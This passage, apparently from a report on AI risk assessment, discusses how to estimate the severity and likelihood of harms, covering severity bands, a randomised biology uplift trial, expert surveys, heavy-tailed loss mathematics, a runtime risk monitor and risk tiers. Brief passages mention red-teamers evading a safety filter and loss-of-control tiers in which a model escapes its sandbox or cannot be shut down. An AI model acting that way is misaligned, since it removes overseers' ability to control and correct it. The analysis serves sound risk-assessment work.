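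$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{ability}) \times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

Test results are evidence about particular steps. For example, if red-teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor would use that figure as partial evidence about the step in which an attacker evades the safeguards. The assessor also has to record the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong.

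For severity, Wisakanto and colleagues use six bands:

| Band | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 20 | A bad multi-car crash |
| Tragic | 20 to 700 | A plane crash |
| Severe | 700 to 40,000 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | The Iraq War |
| Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | The Second World War |
| Globally catastrophic | More than 500 million | A third world war |

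Each band also has equivalents in money, jobs and environmental damage. The lower bands equate one death with $10 million. (The paper prints $40 billion beside 40,000 deaths, which looks like a slip for $400 billion.)

A grid combines the severity band with a likelihood band to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A 1 in 10 chance of 20 deaths (2 expected deaths) and a one-in-a-million chance of 3.5 million deaths (3.5 expected deaths) are both level 5. The levels roughly follow expected deaths, but they are very coarse. The "extreme" severity band covers a 140-fold range of deaths and most likelihood bands cover a tenfold range of probabilities, so two scenarios in the same cell can differ more than a thousandfold in expected deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because they preferred rough answers about many risks to precise answers about a few.

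The main benefit of splitting severity into parts is that a critic can see which step they disagree with. Splitting it can also make severity easier to estimate. Suppose the damage from a cyberattack is the number of organisations hit, times the days each is out of action, times the cost per day, and that the estimates could be wrong by factors of 2, 3 and 2. If all three errors are in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 12. If they are independent, they will partly cancel, and a factor of about 4 is more typical. In a very large attack they probably wouldn't be independent, because the victims would compete for the same repair specialists and take longer to recover.

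The estimate leaves out any scenario that the assessors don't think of, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The summary also takes the highest risk level in each area instead of adding the scenarios together, so ten separate routes to a level 5 harm get the same rating as one. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method takes the highest estimate, which is cautious but means that larger teams will tend to report a higher risk.

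Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events are hard to validate and that another team might not reproduce them. Their tool is a spreadsheet in early user testing, with no published record of forecasts to compare with outcomes. For now, the argument for using it is that writing guesses down makes them easier to correct.

### Measuring one link in the laboratory

In biology, judging severity depends heavily on how a model's test scores relate to what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this relationship. In the trial, 153 novices were given laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

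About four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group, so the true ratio of the completion rates could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. Because individual tasks had more successes, the researchers pooled those results. They estimated that a language model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of the time did well on written biology tests, so these results are good evidence that such scores overstate how much the models help beginners in practice.

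The trial's result is much weaker evidence that the help was negligible, because the interval includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. This uncertainty also compounds across steps. If a dangerous project had three difficult steps and a model gave the same help with each, the combined effect could be anything from 0.4 times to 18 times. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that models from late 2026 are safe.

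Even a precise result would have addressed only the likelihood of a successful attack. The number of deaths from such an attack would depend on the pathogen and how quickly health services responded, and the trial measured neither.

### Asking experts for the size of the harm

Where there are no records or experiments, assessors can ask experts. The research group MIT FutureTech asked experts about 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030, assuming nobody took extra measures against AI risks. The two lowest levels, "negligible" and "minor", involve no deaths. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" means up to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than a million or a threat to humanity's existence.

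Dividing points among levels is better than choosing one level, because it lets an expert express doubt. But the group's chart shows only the experts' average, which hides how much they disagree. An average of 10 points for "catastrophic" could mean that every expert gave it 10, or that one in ten gave it 100 and the rest gave it none.

Other surveys suggest wide disagreement. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Nobody can check either figure soon enough to inform decisions about today's models.

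Each severity level can cover a wide range of harm. Suppose an expert gives 4 points to "severe" and 1 to "catastrophic". The "severe" points contribute between 4 and 40,000 expected deaths, and the "catastrophic" point contributes at least 10,000, with no upper limit except the size of the whole population. Scales can also rank the same harms differently. Wisakanto and colleagues treat 20 deaths and a loss of $200 million as equal, but on MIT FutureTech's scale the deaths are "substantial" and the financial loss is "severe", one level higher. Assessors therefore can't transfer a rating from one scale to another.

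An established way to improve expert surveys is to include questions whose answers the organisers already know, and to give more weight to the experts who do well on them. For AI, these could be questions about the cost of recent incidents. Experts who are right about small incidents may still be wrong about large ones, but the questions would at least identify experts whose ranges are usually too narrow.

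### When the worst cases dominate the average

In the first example of this section, the worst possible loss was 1,000 because the example fixed it there. The economist Martin Weitzman considered what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) concerns the value that people place on avoiding ruin in a hotter world, but the same mathematics applies to damage from AI incidents:

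1. Suppose that the logarithm of the damage, *x*, follows a bell curve with a known mean *μ* and a known spread *σ*. Large losses are rare enough for the average damage to be finite, at exp(*μ* + *σ*²/2).
2. In practice, nobody knows *σ*. Assessors have to learn it from *n* past incidents, and a small sample can easily miss the largest ones, so the true spread may be greater than it looks.
3. To allow for this, they average over every spread that fits the data. Starting with no firm view of *σ*, they get a predictive distribution called Student's *t*. Far from the centre, its density falls only as fast as 1/*x*<sup>n</sup>, which is much slower than a bell curve. It has a heavy tail.
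4. The damage is e<sup>x</sup>, which grows faster than any power of *x* can shrink. The average damage is therefore infinite, however large *n* is:

$$\int^{\infty} e^{x}\, x^{-n}\, dx = \infty$$

Suppose a typical incident costs £1 million and costs typically vary around that figure by a factor of ten. If assessors knew both figures exactly, the chance that the next incident would cost more than £10 billion would be about 1 in 32,000. If they had estimated the figures from five incidents, the chance would be about 1 in 90, and if they had estimated them from fifty, it would be about 1 in 8,000.

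William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and society places unlimited value on avoiding the last stages of ruin. In practice, people will pay only a limited amount to remove a tiny chance of disaster, as the modest budgets for tracking asteroids suggest. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go badly at once, including a failure to change course as the evidence came in.

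He is right that an infinite expected loss is no help to anyone making a decision. There is also a physical limit, because an attack can't destroy more than exists. But a cap doesn't make the problem go away. The table shows the average damage per incident in the same example, for three different caps:

| Largest possible loss | Spread known exactly | Spread learned from 5 incidents | Spread learned from 50 incidents |
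|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | £14 million | £180 million | £18 million |
| £1 trillion | £14 million | £3.8 billion | £21 million |
| £100 trillion, a little over a year of world output | £14 million | £120 billion | £21 million |

With five incidents, the average depends almost entirely on the cap, which is a judgement, but by fifty the cap hardly matters. Weitzman's argument therefore applies most strongly where there are few comparable cases, as with engineered pandemics or loss of control, and much less to ordinary cybercrime. Even fifty incidents help only if future ones resemble them and the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve.

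Nordhaus's point about changing course also supports staged evaluation, because a developer that can withdraw a model doesn't have to accept the full risk of extreme harm. This argument doesn't apply to an open-weight release, or to a disaster that happens too fast for anyone to respond.

### Updating a hidden risk level

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that monitors an AI model in use and continually estimates three hidden risk states, for the model's data, its hardware and the model itself. It predicts how the model will behave, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and updates the estimates. If the estimated risk for one component rises too far, the system can restrict that component.

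In their worked example, which uses invented numbers to show the mechanism, an assistant for doctors gives a confident answer about combining two medicines without citing a source. The system had put the chance of such an answer at 4%, so the answer's surprise score is −log 0.04, or 3.2, above the alarm level of 2.5. The system rates the data risk at 0.98, against a limit of 0.3. It then disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer, which lowers the predicted data risk to 0.02.

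Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected loss, but their system observes neither the losses nor the probabilities of harmful outcomes. In the medical assistant example, the rating of 0.98 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero. A film recommender that began relying on a bad source could get the same rating, although its mistakes would matter far less. The system accounts for severity only through the limits that people set for each component, so someone has to judge severity before the system starts. The system also needs ongoing data from real use, so it could guide staged access but not the decision to begin it.

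The paper proves many guarantees, including one that all the risks will probably stay within their limits for a given period. This guarantee holds only if the system's estimated chances of exceeding the limits are accurate, or wrong by no more than a known margin. Banerjee and Raju state that they have not yet validated the framework experimentally. They suggest deliberately damaging one component, for instance by feeding the model poor data, to see whether the right rating rises. Such a test would show whether the system can locate a fault, but testing its severity estimates would require comparing them with actual losses.

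### Reporting how much anyone knows

A loss estimate of 100 could be based on fifty incidents or on one discussion. Risk scientists recommend stating beside the estimate whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak, depending on factors such as the data, the assumptions and how well the process is understood. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They would also let assessors give a range, such as a 25% to 50% chance, when the evidence doesn't justify a single figure.

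Even careful assessors produce weak knowledge when data are scarce, so a rating of "weak" isn't a criticism of them. Their work may still be better than a careless study with plenty of data. Decision-makers can use the rating to decide whether to look for more evidence or allow a wider margin.

AI evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, the studies reported results without estimating how much they might vary. This omission can change whether a tool is judged fair. Under a common legal rule, a hiring tool is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. A tool that averages 85% passes, but it may fall below 80% quite often if its results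 vary widely.

Wilson and colleagues propose a standard report card for AI risks and say that it still needs empirical testing. They cite some agreement among risk scientists that people find probabilities more informative and trustworthy when they come with a strength-of-knowledge rating. This finding concerns communication, and there seems to be no evidence yet that such ratings improve decisions about AI models.

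Ratings of how strong a developer's knowledge is would be more likely to affect decisions if a policy attached a consequence to them. For example, the developer could use the average loss when its knowledge is strong and the highest plausible loss when it is weak. If the chance of danger is 2%, the average loss is 100 and the highest plausible loss is 1,000, a developer with strong knowledge would release the model without safeguards, because 2% is below the 4.8% threshold for using them. With weak knowledge, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, so the developer would use safeguards. Without such a rule, the developer could report weak knowledge and still make the same decision.

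### What can be refined before release

Estimates of severity are easiest to refine for cyberattacks. Before release, a developer or regulator can count the organisations that run a vulnerable piece of software, look up what past outages cost per day, and hold drills to see how long recovery takes. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) adds that minor harms should appear before major ones, because attackers will use AI on weak systems before it can defeat strong ones. Reports of these early attacks would improve the estimates.

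That assumes abilities rise gradually, and they may not. After a jump like the one in OpenAI's results on the Zero Energy network, the first serious attack could come before there have been many minor ones. Also, no one can measure beforehand how many attackers will strike at once, or whether one flaw will disable thousands of organisations together. A developer can only set an upper bound for these.

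For a biological attack, researchers can use past outbreaks to estimate how many people a known disease would kill at a given speed of response. They can refine estimates of AI's effect on individual laboratory steps by running more trials like the one on novices, provided they use current models. But they cannot estimate how much worse than any known disease an AI-assisted pathogen might be, because no past outbreak provides that evidence and nobody could responsibly run the experiment.

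Severity is hardest to judge for loss of control, because the possible outcomes range from a nuisance to a catastrophe. Caputo and colleagues suggest describing a few representative scenarios, then treating the full scenario as the highest tier and a partial version of it as a lower one. A model that tries to leave its sandbox might be in the lowest tier, one that reaches outside systems in the next, and one that nobody can shut down in the highest. These tiers rank the outcomes without showing how severe each one is, but they still let a developer decide in advance what to do at each tier.

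When developers can only estimate an upper bound on severity, they can often lower that bound by restricting a model's tools, permissions and number of users. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the possible loss from 100 to 10 raises the chance of danger at which safeguards become worthwhile from 4.8% to 33%. Few tests could lower the estimated chance of danger enough to make as much difference. But the restrictions must apply during testing as well as after release, and they do not help with open-weight models.
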